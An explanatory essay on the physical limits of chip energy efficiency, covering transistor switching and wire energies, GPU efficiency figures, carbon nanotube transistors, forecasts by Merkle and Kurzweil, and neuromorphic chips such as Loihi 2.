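Manufacturers name each generation of their technology after a length, recently "3 nm" and "2 nm". Cao and colleagues note that since the 22 nm generation these lengths have become increasingly smaller than the transistor's physical dimensions. According to the 2022 roadmap that Ho and colleagues quote, neighbouring gates on a "3 nm" process are 48 nanometres apart. The H100 is made on a slightly older process, and its 80 billion transistors take up an average of about 10,000 square nanometres each, the area of a square 100 nanometres on a side.

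No part of a "2 nm" transistor has to be 2 nanometres long. The name means only that the process is newer than the same maker's "3 nm" one. To judge how much better it is, a buyer needs the number of transistors per square millimetre and their speed and power at a given voltage. A silicon gate that really was 2 nanometres long would be a poor switch, because an electron would get through a 0.5 eV barrier of that length on about one attempt in 550, according to the tunnelling formula.

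### The energy to switch transistors

Ho and colleagues estimated how many floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, a conventional silicon chip could ever perform per joule. They chose FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits, because operations on shorter numbers use less energy and so give an optimistic limit. They estimated the energy needed to switch transistors and charge wires.

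The paper estimates that one switching event takes 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J, based on earlier studies. This is about 10 to 350 times the Landauer bound at 300 K. The paper gives the bound as 4 × 10^-21 J, which is k_B T without the factor of ln 2, but the energy range does not depend on this value. The extra energy makes switching reliable, and conventional CMOS turns it into heat at each switch.

The lower end of this range is too low for reliable logic. A barrier of 3 × 10^-20 J is 7.2 k_B T, so heat would carry an electron across it on about one attempt in 1,400. An operation that switched 30 such transistors would fail about 2% of the time. At the middle of the range, 1.7 × 10^-19 J, the chance of an error is 7 × 10^-19. At that rate, a chip with the H100's transistor count and clock speed would make about ten errors a second if a tenth of its transistors switched in each cycle. A neural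 network might tolerate that, but the chip's control circuits would need error correction.

The number of transistors comes from a circuit that multiplies two four-bit integers. It has 16 AND gates with 6 transistors each, 8 full adders with 28 each and 4 half adders with 12 each, for a total of 368. Ho and colleagues rounded this down to 300 because designers can save a few transistors by designing the circuit as a whole. In practice, about 10% of transistors switch in a cycle, so about 30 switch per operation. For the upper estimate, they counted all 300 and multiplied by ten to account for control circuits, which gives 3,000.

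The factor of ten is based on the H100. Its transistor count and clock speed imply 148,000 transistors for each FP16 (16-bit) operation it completes per cycle. If at least a third of these serve such operations, which is a guess, each operation uses at least 49,000 transistors, about ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

Multiplying the ranges gives 9 × 10^-19 to 3 × 10^-15 J per operation, so switching alone would limit a chip to between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/J.

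### The energy to charge wires

Each transistor that switches also has to charge a wire. A chip wire has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre. Ho and colleagues found that roadmaps published between 2007 and 2022 show no improvement in this value. Making a wire thinner hardly lowers it, because much of the capacitance comes from the fields between neighbouring wires. A better insulator could lower it by at most a factor of four.

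Charging a capacitor from a fixed supply wastes ½CV² in the transistor that connects it, and draining it wastes another ½CV². The full cycle therefore uses CV², as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Nanoelectronics* shows. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. Charging and draining a wire of that length at 0.7 volts moves only about 200 electrons onto it and uses 2.4 × 10^-17 J, about 8,000 times the Landauer bound.

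By the same formula, one millimetre of chip wire stores about nine times as much energy as Merkle's millimetre of myelinated axon. The wire's capacitance is 2 × 10^-13 F, less than a quarter of the axon's, but its voltage is more than six times as high.

Ho and colleagues assumed that the length of wire per transistor in future chips would remain about five times the distance between gates. The table lists their ranges for the wires beside those for switching.

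| Quantity | Least efficient case | Most efficient case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 10^-18 J | 3 × 10^-20 J |
| Transistors switched, or wires charged, per operation | 3,000 | 30 |
| **Limit from switching** | 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/J | 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/J |
| Wire capacitance | 2 pF/cm | 0.2 pF/cm |
| Wire length per transistor | 190 nm | 12.5 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.6 V | 0.1 V |
| **Limit from wires, as printed** | 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/J | 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/J |
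| **Limit from wires, corrected** | 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP/J | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/J |

The range that Ho and colleagues print for wires is wrong. Their formula has V², but their numbers follow from using V instead. The last row gives the corrected range.

The most efficient case for wires is physically impossible. Each wire would carry a sixth of an electron's charge, and its signal energy of 2.5 × 10^-21 J would be less than k_B T, so the signal would be lost in thermal noise. A wire length of 12.5 nanometres also requires transistors only 2.5 nanometres wide, with gates about as long as one cell of the silicon crystal. Tunnelling would prevent silicon transistors this small from working.

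### Leakage and the combined limit

Ho and colleagues left leakage out of their final sum because they calculated that it would be negligible. 80 billion modern fin transistors, each with a leakage current of 2 × 10^-13 amperes, would dissipate only 0.01 watts. But Muralidhar and colleagues put leakage at 20 to 40% of a microprocessor's power, which would be at least 140 watts for an H100. The most likely explanation is that fast chips use transistors with a low threshold voltage, which leak far more than the low-leakage type in the calculation.

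The assumption is weakest at the low voltages in the estimate, because a chip with both very low voltage and very low leakage would be slow. At 0.1 volts, under the rule of 60 millivolts per decade, a transistor can carry at most 46 times as much current when on as when off. With the leakage that Ho and colleagues assume for future transistors, at most 3 × 10^-15 amperes, the "on" current would be less than a million electrons a second. Moving one electron would take about a microsecond, or about two thousand clock cycles of an H100.

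Ho and colleagues combined the switching and wire energies by drawing random values from each range, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and with some correlation between them, and adding the two energies. The results had a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule and a standard deviation of 0.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so one standard deviation either way covers 9 × 10^14 to 2.4 × 10^16.

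With every quantity at the middle of its range, switching and wires use about the same energy per operation, 5.2 × 10^-17 J and 5.5 × 10^-17 J. Together they allow 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. The average over random draws is lower because in most draws one of the two uses much more energy than the other. A rough version of the same calculation, with V² and no correlations, gives about 5 × 10^15, and replacing V² with V gives about half that. The headline figure therefore seems to come from the correct formula, despite the misprinted range.

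At the time, the H100 performed 1.4 × 10^12 FP16 operations per joule. To compare this with an FP4 limit, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The FP4 limit then converts to 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieved.

### What the estimate leaves out

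The limit applies to conventional digital chips that store information as electric charge. Ho and colleagues exclude analogue circuits, optical links, devices based on electron spin, carbon nanotubes and other engineered nanomaterials, and designs that compute inside the memory.

Above all, they exclude reversible logic. In ordinary CMOS, a transistor connects a wire abruptly to the full supply voltage, which wastes ½CV² however good the transistor is. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the loss is about (RC/t)CV², where R is the resistance of the path. When t is 100 times the charging time RC, the loss is a fiftieth of that in ordinary CMOS. The circuit can then recover most of the stored energy by lowering the voltage equally slowly. Such a chip would need a different design throughout, but it would not be limited to 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule.

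The estimate is also too generous because Ho and colleagues count only the short wires within the arithmetic unit. They leave out reads from external memory, which they put at about 5 picojoules per bit, or 20 picojoules for an FP4 number. An operation at their limit uses 2.1 × 10^-16 J, so the chip would have to use each number it fetched about 94,000 times before the fetching energy per operation fell to the energy for the arithmetic. Large matrix multiplications reuse numbers many times, but most programs reuse them far less than this.

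### How much room the newest chips have left

Manufacturers' figures for newer chips need careful reading, because manufacturers can get higher ones by using lower-precision numbers, counting multiplications by zero that the chip skips, or leaving out part of the power use. NVIDIA lists its 2026 Rubin GPU at 50 petaFLOP/s (5 × 10^16 operations a second) in the 4-bit format FP4. This is a "sparse" figure, which includes the skipped multiplications. The dense figure, which counts only the operations performed, is 35 petaFLOP/s in FP4 and 4 petaFLOP/s in the 16-bit format FP16.

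NVIDIA also gives figures for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of these GPUs. Each GPU's share of the power is 2,500 watts, including cooling, networking and other processors. At that power the site performs 1.4 × 10^13 dense FP4 operations per joule, or 1.6 × 10^12 in FP16.

A GPU from the 2025 generation, Blackwell, reaches about 10 petaFLOP/s. This estimate comes from Rubin's 35 petaFLOP/s, which Tom's Hardware reports is 3.5 times the rate of the Blackwell GB200. SemiAnalysis gives the same ratio for dense operations. The Blackwell GPU alone is rated at about 1,200 watts.

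| GPU | Format (dense) | Power counted | Operations per joule | Factor below the estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP16 | GPU only | 1.4 × 10^12 | 207 |
| Blackwell GB200 | FP4 | GPU only | about 8 × 10^12 | about 560 |
| Rubin | FP4 | Whole site | 1.4 × 10^13 | 340 |
| Rubin | FP16 | Whole site | 1.6 × 10^12 | 180 |

Rubin's two rows differ because real chips do not follow the square rule. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes Rubin about nine times as fast, not 16 times as the rule predicts. The Rubin and H100 rows for FP16 look similar because only Rubin's includes the power used by the rest of the data centre. If half of the site's power reached the GPUs, Rubin would perform 3.2 × 10^12 FP16 operations per joule, more than twice as many as the H100, and would be about 90 times below the limit.

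All these figures are peak rates. Rubin's memory can deliver 19.2 terabytes a second, or about 4 × 10^13 FP4 numbers, so the chip has to use each number about 900 times to keep its arithmetic units busy. Many AI workloads reuse numbers less than this, so their efficiency is further from the limit than the table shows.

The next gain in energy efficiency may be modest. Hashrate Index, an industry website, expects a 600-kilowatt rack of Rubin Ultra GPUs in the second half of 2027 with 15 exaFLOP/s (1.5 × 10^19 operations a second) in FP4, or 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule. TechSpot also gives 15 exaFLOP/s and describes it as inference performance, which NVIDIA quotes as sparse figures for Rubin. Rubin's sparse figure is 2 × 10^13 operations per joule for a whole site. If the Rubin Ultra figure is also sparse, the gain would be at most 25%, because the rack's power excludes the site's cooling.

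Ho and colleagues report that GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 340-fold gain would take 23 years. Shrinking transistors will provide little of that gain, according to the 2022 roadmap, which projects that the distance between gates will fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. The roadmap also projects a supply voltage of 0.6 volts and no change in wire capacitance. With those figures, the energy to charge a typical wire would fall by a factor of 1.7 under Ho and colleagues' formula.

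With these wires, an operation that charged 300 of them would use 4 × 10^-15 J. The chip would perform 2.4 × 10^14 operations per joule, 17 times Rubin's whole-site figure but only a twentieth of the headline limit. Most of that 17-fold gain would have to come from better design, such as fewer wires per operation and less energy spent outside the arithmetic units. Reaching the headline limit, a gain of several hundred times, requires much lower voltages or much smaller devices than those in the roadmap.

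### The smallest possible switch

Zhirnov and colleagues approached the limits from the opposite direction. Instead of starting with real chips, they asked how small and fast any switch could be if it used one electron and the least possible energy. They took that energy to be k_B T ln 2 and applied Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that an electron confined to a small space must have a wide spread of momentum. This gives a smallest size of

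x = ħ/√(2m k_B T ln 2) ≈ 1.5 nanometres

at 300 K, with m the normal mass of an electron. A related formula for time, ħ/(k_B T ln 2), gives a fastest switching time of 0.04 picoseconds.

A square centimetre could hold about 5 × 10^13 such switches, nearly 5,000 times as many as the H100 has transistors per square centimetre. If they all switched at full speed, they would give off about 3.7 million watts, roughly 600 times as much as the same area of the Sun's surface. If power were limited to 100 watts, each could switch only 740 million times a second, less than half the H100's clock rate. Even that rate is too optimistic, because a switch with a barrier of k_B T ln 2 is wrong half the time. With a barrier of 40 k_B T, the rate would fall to about 13 million times a second.

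Zhirnov and colleagues concluded that engineers would soon have to choose between packing switches more densely and running them faster. They compared their model with a 2001 roadmap that projected 9-nanometre gates and 93 watts per square centimetre for 2016. The H100's 86 watts per square centimetre is close to the projected power density. Gates have not become that short, and the newer roadmap that Cao and colleagues cite does not project that they will.

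The minimum size of 1.5 nanometres is less certain. Lent, Liu and Lu (2006), in *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata and the limits to binary logic*, object that the derivation treats the electron as if it moved freely, although the device needs a barrier to work as a switch. A narrower switch can work if its barrier is higher, with half the width requiring four times the height. The real limit is the size of atoms, because engineers can't build barriers from anything smaller. Chemists had already made molecules that store a bit by moving a charge about 0.6 nanometres.

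Lent and colleagues also deny that a switch must turn its barrier energy into heat, and Jun and colleagues' bead experiment supports them. But they agree that heat is a severe obstacle in irreversible circuits like today's, where each switch does lose its signal energy. They estimate that devices one nanometre square, each losing 0.1 eV per cycle at 100 gigahertz, would give off 160 kilowatts per square centimetre, about 160 times the most that water cooling could remove.

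## Carbon nanotube transistors and molecular-scale computers

A silicon transistor's gate loses much of its control over the channel when it is shorter than about 10 nanometres. One remedy is a thinner channel. In a carbon nanotube transistor, the channel is one or more tubes about a nanometre across, each a rolled-up sheet of carbon one atom thick. Engineers have long projected that such transistors could outperform silicon ones about tenfold, and results from single devices support this projection. But the nanotube computers built so far are much slower and less efficient than silicon ones, because millions of tubes are hard to sort, place and connect.

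### Why a nanotube makes a good channel

A gate acts most strongly on the electrons closest to it. In a thick channel, some electrons flow too far from the gate for it to stop them, so the transistor leaks. A nanotube is so thin that the gate can control all of its electrons. *High-Performance Carbon Nanotube Electronic Devices* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) reports that a nanotube transistor with a 5-nanometre gate needed 73 millivolts to change its current tenfold. A silicon transistor of that size needs 85 millivolts even with the gate wrapped all the way round, and the thermal minimum is 60 millivolts. To cut the current by a factor of 100,000, the nanotube transistor needs 0.37 volts and the silicon one needs 0.43. Switching energy grows as the square of the voltage, so the nanotube transistor uses about a quarter less energy per switch.

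Electrons also move easily along a tube. In very thin silicon, they scatter off the rough surfaces, whereas a nanotube has no loose bonds because each carbon atom bonds to three neighbours. At low fields, an electron travels 200 to 500 nanometres between collisions. At high fields, it travels only 10 to 15 nanometres, still enough for many electrons to cross a 10-nanometre channel without a collision.

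A tube therefore carries a large current for its size, about 10 microamperes according to the commentary *Carbon nanotubes*. Zhang and colleagues cite transistors with 10-nanometre gates that carried 17.5 and 20 microamperes at 0.4 volts. A chip that ran at 0.4 volts instead of 0.7 would use a third as much energy to charge the same wires, a bigger saving than better gate control provides.

### What a nanotube leaves unchanged

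An ordinary nanotube transistor switches off by raising a barrier, as a silicon one does, so it too needs at least 60 millivolts for a tenfold change in current. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), another review, treats this value as the ideal for a defect-free tube. A few experimental designs get below 60 millivolts by filtering out the most energetic electrons before they reach the barrier.

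Sawant, Lara and Léonard (2025) note in *Non-ideal subthreshold swing in aligned carbon nanotube transistors* that the subthreshold swing of real devices is often three to four times the thermal limit, or 180 to 240 millivolts per tenfold change in current. At 0.4 volts, such a transistor carries at most 50 to 170 times as much current when on as when off, compared with 4.6 million times for an ideal one. Their simulations suggest that charges trapped near the tubes could be the cause, and that one trapping site for every two square nanometres is enough. If so, manufacturers could fix the problem by removing a few sites per tube.

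A nanotube's small band gap is harder to avoid. The band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, is 0.4 to 0.7 eV in these tubes, compared with 1.1 eV in silicon. A smaller gap makes it easier for electrons to tunnel into the channel when the transistor is off.

The wires' capacitance also stays the same, since it depends on their length, spacing and insulation. Zhang and colleagues cite a transistor with a 5-nanometre gate and an intrinsic delay of 43 femtoseconds (0.043 picoseconds), close to the minimum that Zhirnov and colleagues derived for any switch. But the intrinsic delay includes only the time to charge the transistor itself. A tube carrying 17.5 microamperes would take 1.1 picoseconds to charge the 240 nanometres of wire that an H100 has per transistor, 26 times as long. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* likewise concludes that wires and the inputs of neighbouring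 gates will determine how well nanotube logic performs.

### From 178 transistors to a processor

*Carbon nanotube computer* (Shulaker, Hills and Patil, 2013) described the first computer made from nanotubes, a 178-transistor machine that their group built at Stanford University. It worked on one bit at a time and had a single instruction, which subtracted and then jumped to another step if the result was negative. According to Physics World, this instruction is enough in principle for any calculation. The machine used a separate memory and could count, sort numbers and alternate between the two tasks. All its transistors were of one type, so some of its gates drew current continuously, which CMOS avoids.

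In MIT Technology Review's *The First Carbon Nanotube Computer* (2013), project co-leader Subhasish Mitra compares the machine to Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971. The comparison is generous to the nanotube computer, since the 4004 had about 2,300 transistors and worked on four bits at a time.

Six years later, *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (Hills, Lau and colleagues, 2019) presented RV16X-NANO, a 16-bit processor with 14,702 transistors, including both n-type and p-type. It runs instructions from RISC-V, a standard set that commercial chips also use, and its first program printed a greeting.

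The test equipment limited the processor to 10 kilohertz. A simulation based on measurements of the transistors gave a maximum speed of 1.19 megahertz. A signal may pass through up to 86 logic stages in one cycle, so each stage takes roughly 10 nanoseconds, some 230,000 times the intrinsic delay of the best single device. The stages are slow partly because the transistors are large. The chip contains more than 10 million tubes, about 700 per transistor. At the 40 to 60 tubes per micrometre that Hills and colleagues achieved, an average transistor must be more than 10 micrometres wide. An H100 has about 320,000 times as many transistors per square millimetre as this chip.

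RV16X-NANO used 969 microwatts, or 66 nanowatts per transistor, nearly all of it leakage. An H100 at full power uses 9 nanowatts per transistor and runs more than 100,000 times as fast.

Later chips have had fewer transistors. *A carbon-nanotube-based tensor processing unit* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip built at Peking University with 3,000 nanotube transistors. The chip multiplies matrices, the main operation in neural networks. Each cell in its grid multiplies two-bit numbers, adds the result to a running total and passes data to its neighbours. A small neural network running on the chip correctly identified up to 88% of handwritten digits, while ordinary software exceeds 99% on the same test.

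In 2025 researchers at Beihang University and Peking University built a 501-stage ring oscillator, a loop of inverters that keeps switching itself. Beihang University's *Beihang-PKU joint team achieves breakthrough in key technology* (2025) reports a delay of 10.3 nanoseconds, presumably per stage, after a heavy dose of gamma rays. The team designed it to resist radiation rather than to be fast. Zhang and colleagues cite a five-stage ring oscillator from 2020 that ran at more than 8 gigahertz, or about 12 picoseconds per stage.

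| Year | Device | Nanotube transistors | Measured | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | One-bit computer | 178 | Counts and sorts | – |
| 2019 | RV16X-NANO | 14,702 | 10 kHz, 969 µW | 1.19 MHz |
| 2024 | Tensor processor | 3,000 | 88% of digits, 295 µW | 850 MHz and 10^12 operations per joule, for an 8-bit version |
| 2025 | 501-stage ring oscillator | 1,004 | 10.3 ns delay | – |

Evertiq's *IBM debuts ‘world’s first’ sub-1 nanometer chip technology* (2026) reports a silicon process that fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, almost seven million times as many as RV16X-NANO has. IBM's evidence that the new transistors work includes a functioning inverter, so this process too is some way from producing a finished processor.

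### Stacking transistors

The most practical advantage of nanotubes so far may be that manufacturers can add them to a chip at low temperature. Making silicon transistors requires temperatures above 1,000 °C, which would destroy any wires already in place. Hills and colleagues made the nanotubes separately, deposited them on the wafer from a liquid and never heated the wafer above 325 °C, so they could put wires both below and above the transistors.

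Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (2025) describes a chip that four American universities developed with the manufacturer SkyWater. Its memory and nanotube transistors sit above a layer of silicon transistors. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025), the design reads memory four times as fast and does four times as much computation as a design with the same area and delay but no nanotubes. The gain comes from stacking and short vertical connections, so the nanotube transistors only had to match the silicon ones.

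TrendForce's *Chinese Team Achieved Major Breakthrough in Carbon Nanotube CFET Architecture* (2026) reports the first logic circuits in which one nanotube transistor sits directly on top of another of the opposite type. The Peking University team built inverters that worked at supply voltages from 0.2 to 1 volt, a memory cell and a five-stage ring oscillator. Companies such as TSMC and Samsung are developing the same arrangement in silicon and have moved past the proof-of-concept stage.

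### Sorting, aligning and connecting the tubes

Whether a nanotube is semiconducting or metallic depends on the angle at which its carbon sheet is rolled. About a third are metallic, and a transistor's gate cannot switch these off. Hills and colleagues calculated that a circuit with a million logic gates would need tubes that are 99.999999% semiconducting, but the best they could obtain were about 99.99% pure. At that purity, RV16X-NANO contains around 1,000 metallic tubes, enough for one transistor in 15 to have one.

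They solved this through circuit design. A metallic tube shifts a gate's output voltage, and some pairs of gates tolerate the shift better than others. In tests on a million combinations, more than 99.99% of pairs still passed signals correctly when both gates were the same kind, but only about 97% did when a NAND gate fed a NOR gate. They therefore avoided the weak pairs, which added up to 10% to energy use, 10% to delay and 20% to area. This relaxes the purity requirement 10,000-fold, but the metallic tubes remain and still leak. Si and colleagues later reached a purity of 99.9999%.

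Tubes also clump together. Hills and colleagues coated the wafer with a polymer that held single tubes in place, then shook the clumps loose with ultrasound, which left fewer than one clump in 250. Using this method and a more uniform way of making the two types of transistor, they built 14,400 NOR gates for one test, and all of them worked. That result is impressive, but the test was too small to show that the gates are reliable enough for a large chip. The true failure rate could still be as high as one in 4,800, which would mean about 200 bad gates in a circuit of a million.

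Tubes that cross at random add resistance where they touch, so fast transistors need parallel, closely spaced tubes. The spacing required depends on the resistance of the contacts between the tubes and the metal. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum of 6.45 kilohms for connecting a tube to metal, and good contacts have 10 to 15 kilohms. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry target of 232 ohms for transistors after 2031, which would take 43 to 65 such tubes in parallel per micrometre of width. But those contacts are too long for a dense chip. When the metal covers only about 20 nanometres of the tube's side, the resistance rises to 90 kilohms, and the target would require 390 tubes per micrometre. Bonding the metal to the tube's end gives 36 kilohms with a 10-nanometre contact and reduces the number to 155, but the process is difficult.

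### Projected and measured gains

Most projections for nanotubes concern the energy-delay product, the energy an operation uses multiplied by the time it takes. *Carbon Nanotube Computer* (Mitra, 2014) projected a more than tenfold improvement over silicon. A chip that used a third of the energy and ran about three times as fast would achieve a tenfold improvement, so the projection does not imply that nanotube chips would use a tenth of the energy.

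Single transistors have come close to the projection. The device with a 43-femtosecond delay had about a tenth the energy-delay product of a comparable silicon transistor. Another, from 2017, performed twice as well as advanced silicon on half the energy, a fourfold gain. Neither figure accounts for the long wires in a processor. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Canopy*, also warn that differences between nanotube transistors erode the gain, because a circuit has to allow for its worst transistors.

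No complete nanotube processor has shown a gain over silicon. The simulated 8-bit version of the tensor processor would perform 10^12 operations per joule, fewer than the 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations of an H100. The simulated design uses 180-nanometre technology, which silicon chipmakers adopted around 1999, so it might improve greatly if someone could shrink it. A tenfold gain is a reasonable estimate of what good tubes could achieve in a mature manufacturing process, which nobody has yet developed.

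### Merkle's desktop computer

Some forecasts go far beyond a factor of ten. In 1989 Merkle predicted that mature nanotechnology would produce a desktop computer capable of 10^25 gate operations a second, equal to between a billion and a trillion people. He divided 10^25 by his estimate for the brain, 10^13 to 10^16 operations a second. This treats one gate operation as equal to one operation in the brain, such as an addition. Adding two 8-bit numbers takes about 40 gates, so the comparison overstates the computer's power relative to the brain by at least that factor.

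Power is a bigger obstacle. If each operation erases one bit at the Landauer bound, the machine gives off

10^25 × 2.87 × 10^-21 J = 29 kilowatts,

about as much as ten electric heaters. At a more realistic 10^-19 J per operation, it gives off 1 megawatt. Even that is optimistic, because 10^-19 J is only 24 k_B T, and heat would cause some 3 × 10^14 errors a second. With the wires of an H100 and a supply of 0.4 volts, each operation would use 7.7 × 10^-18 J and the machine 77 megawatts. A desktop computer that discards information at every step cannot do what Merkle predicted.

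### Kurzweil's cubic inch

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that a cubic inch of fully developed nanotube circuitry would be up to a hundred million times as powerful as the human brain. He put the brain at 10^16 calculations a second, so the cube would have to perform 10^24. At a clock rate of 1 gigahertz, that would take 10^15 switches, which would fit in the cube if each occupied a space 250 nanometres across.

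Heat is again the problem. The maximum for cooling a flat chip is 1,000 watts per square centimetre. If water removed heat at that rate from all six faces of the cube, the cube could give off 39 kilowatts. But if it conducted heat like silicon, its centre would then be about 570 °C hotter than its faces, so it would overheat at a much lower power. Nanotubes can conduct heat 40 times as well as silicon, but only along their length, so the cube would probably need cooling channels inside.

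At 7.7 × 10^-18 J per gate operation, 39 kilowatts is enough for 5 × 10^21 operations a second. A 16-bit multiplication takes about a thousand gate operations, so the cube could do about 5 × 10^18 multiplications a second, or 500 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain. His claim that the cube could far outdo a brain still holds by his own measure, but his factor of a hundred million is about 200,000 times too high. On the brain's 20 watts, the same cube would manage only a quarter of his figure for the brain.

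### What reversible operation or more space would change

A larger machine is easier to cool, but if its circuits are irreversible, it uses as much energy per operation as a smaller one. At 10^-19 J per operation, a machine performing 10^25 operations a second uses 1 megawatt, whether it fills a desktop case or a warehouse.

In reversible circuits, extra space does save energy. If a circuit charges and drains its wires gradually, taking a time t for each, it loses about 2(RC/t)CV² per operation. Running half as fast halves the loss, and twice as many switches make up for the lost speed. The saving ends when the switches become so slow that they lose more through leakage than through charging. The two losses are equal, and their sum is smallest, when the energy per operation is

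E = 4CV² √(I_off/I_on),

where I_on and I_off are the currents through a transistor that is on and off.

The table applies this formula to Merkle's machine. It assumes 240 nanometres of wire per switch, a current of 17.5 microamperes and the ideal slope of 60 millivolts. The last column divides a 10-litre case equally among the switches.

| Supply voltage | Power, ordinary switching | Power, gradual switching | Time per operation | Switches needed | Width of space per switch |
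|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 V | 77 MW | 140 kW | 4.7 ns | 5 × 10^16 | 600 nm |
| 0.5 V | 120 MW | 33 kW | 40 ns | 4 × 10^17 | 290 nm |
| 0.6 V | 170 MW | 7 kW | 330 ns | 3 × 10^18 | 145 nm |

Unlike ordinary switching, gradual switching favours a higher voltage, because the higher voltage suppresses leakage. Reversible nanotube circuits could therefore, in principle, reduce the power use of Merkle's machine to a few kilowatts. But they would have to avoid nearly all erasure, since a machine limited to 1 kilowatt could erase a bit in at most one in 29 operations, even if it lost no energy in any other way.

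Real nanotube transistors leak far too much for this. The 2017 device that used half the energy of silicon leaked 4 nanoamperes at 0.5 volts, about 50,000 times the ideal value in the table. With that leakage, the minimum power at 0.5 volts would be 7 megawatts instead of 33 kilowatts. But Merkle's forecast did not depend on transistors, and a switch with moving parts doesn't have to leak at all. In 1992 the engineer Eric Drexler published designs for logic made of sliding molecular rods, but nobody has built a computer from them.

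## Chips built to work like brains

A better transistor saves little energy if a chip still has to fetch its data from far away. This is a serious problem for neural networks, which multiply each input by a weight, a stored number that sets the strength of one connection. A large network has billions of weights. Neuromorphic chips reduce this data movement by copying features of nervous tissue, such as placing memory beside the circuits that do the arithmetic or sending signals only when a neuron fires.

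### What it takes to move the weights

Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022) estimates the energy for a network the size of a brain. Suppose that its weights take up 10^15 bits, in memory chips 3 centimetres from the processor. Sending a bit along a chip wire uses about 10^-19 J per nanometre, which is also what the wires of an H100 use at 0.7 volts. Each time the network runs, every weight has to make the trip:

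10^15 bits × 10^-19 J per nanometre × (3 × 10^7 nanometres) = 3,000 J.

At 100 passes a second this comes to 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the power of a brain, not counting the processor's multiplications. The assumed energy works out at 3 picojoules per bit, which is realistic because reading real external memory takes about 5. The network could also be larger. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, put the weights of a human brain at roughly a petabyte, eight times as many bits as assumed here.

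A computer can spread this energy over many inputs. If it fetches a weight once and applies it to 1,000 inputs, each input accounts for only 3 J of the 3,000. The wires still use 300 kilowatts, but they now serve 1,000 copies of the network, at 300 watts each. Companies run language models this way, producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, ran a model with 3 billion weights on an L4, a low-power NVIDIA GPU. The GPU used 0.67 J per token when serving one user and 0.052 J per token when serving 64 users together, assuming it drew its rated power both times.

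That is a 13-fold saving from 64-fold reuse, but each user waited five times as long for a token. Reuse also requires many inputs to be ready at once. A single mind has only one stream of experience, in which each state depends on the one before.

A brain avoids the problem by keeping each weight at the synapse that uses it, so only the neurons' signals have to travel. A brain has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, and Cannell estimates that the traffic falls by the same factor. The saving is smaller when all the branches of an axon are counted. With 10^11 neurons and 100 millimetres of axon each, silicon wires would need 1 joule to carry one signal from every neuron, or 100 watts at 100 passes a second. That is still 3,000 times less than moving the weights. Since most neurons fire about once a second or less, about 1 watt would be enough.

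### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 follows this plan with ordinary digital circuits. Each chip has 120 small processors, called neuro-cores, each with its own memory for the weights and the state of its neurons. A neuron is a short program that adds up incoming messages and sends its own only if the result meets a set condition. A message can be a plain spike or carry a number. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), one chip supports up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses.

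Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 of these chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. It supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with thousands for a human cortical neuron. Intel gives its top speed as 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, with 8-bit weights, and its maximum power as 2,600 watts. Dividing the power by the speed gives 6.8 picojoules per operation, although nobody measured the two together.

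Intel also advertises 15 trillion operations per joule, or 0.067 picojoules each, which is a hundred times better. According to the small print, Intel fed random noise to a network from which it had removed nine connections in ten, and only a tenth of the neurons were active at a time. The chip therefore did only about one of every 100 operations in the full network. If Intel counted all 100, as the size of the figure suggests, each operation the chip performed took about 7 picojoules, or 13 for a multiplication and an addition together if Intel counted those as two operations.

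Such a machine would be fast enough to match a brain, but its storage would be too small. On Lennie's energy budget, the human cortex handles about 5 × 10^13 synaptic events a second, a seventh of Hala Point's top rate. Holding 10^14 weights would take about 780 Hala Points, which together would draw up to 2 megawatts, and most of their circuits would be idle.

### A fly's brain and a language model on Loihi 2

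Wang and colleagues used Loihi 2 to simulate the brain of an adult fruit fly from its connectome, a map of its neurons and synapses. The fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They merged the synapses into 15 million connections. The simulation needed 12 chips, whose combined nominal capacity is nearly a hundred times the size of this network, because the brain's wiring is irregular. Some neurons receive input from more than 10,000 others, too many to fit easily in the small memory of a single core.

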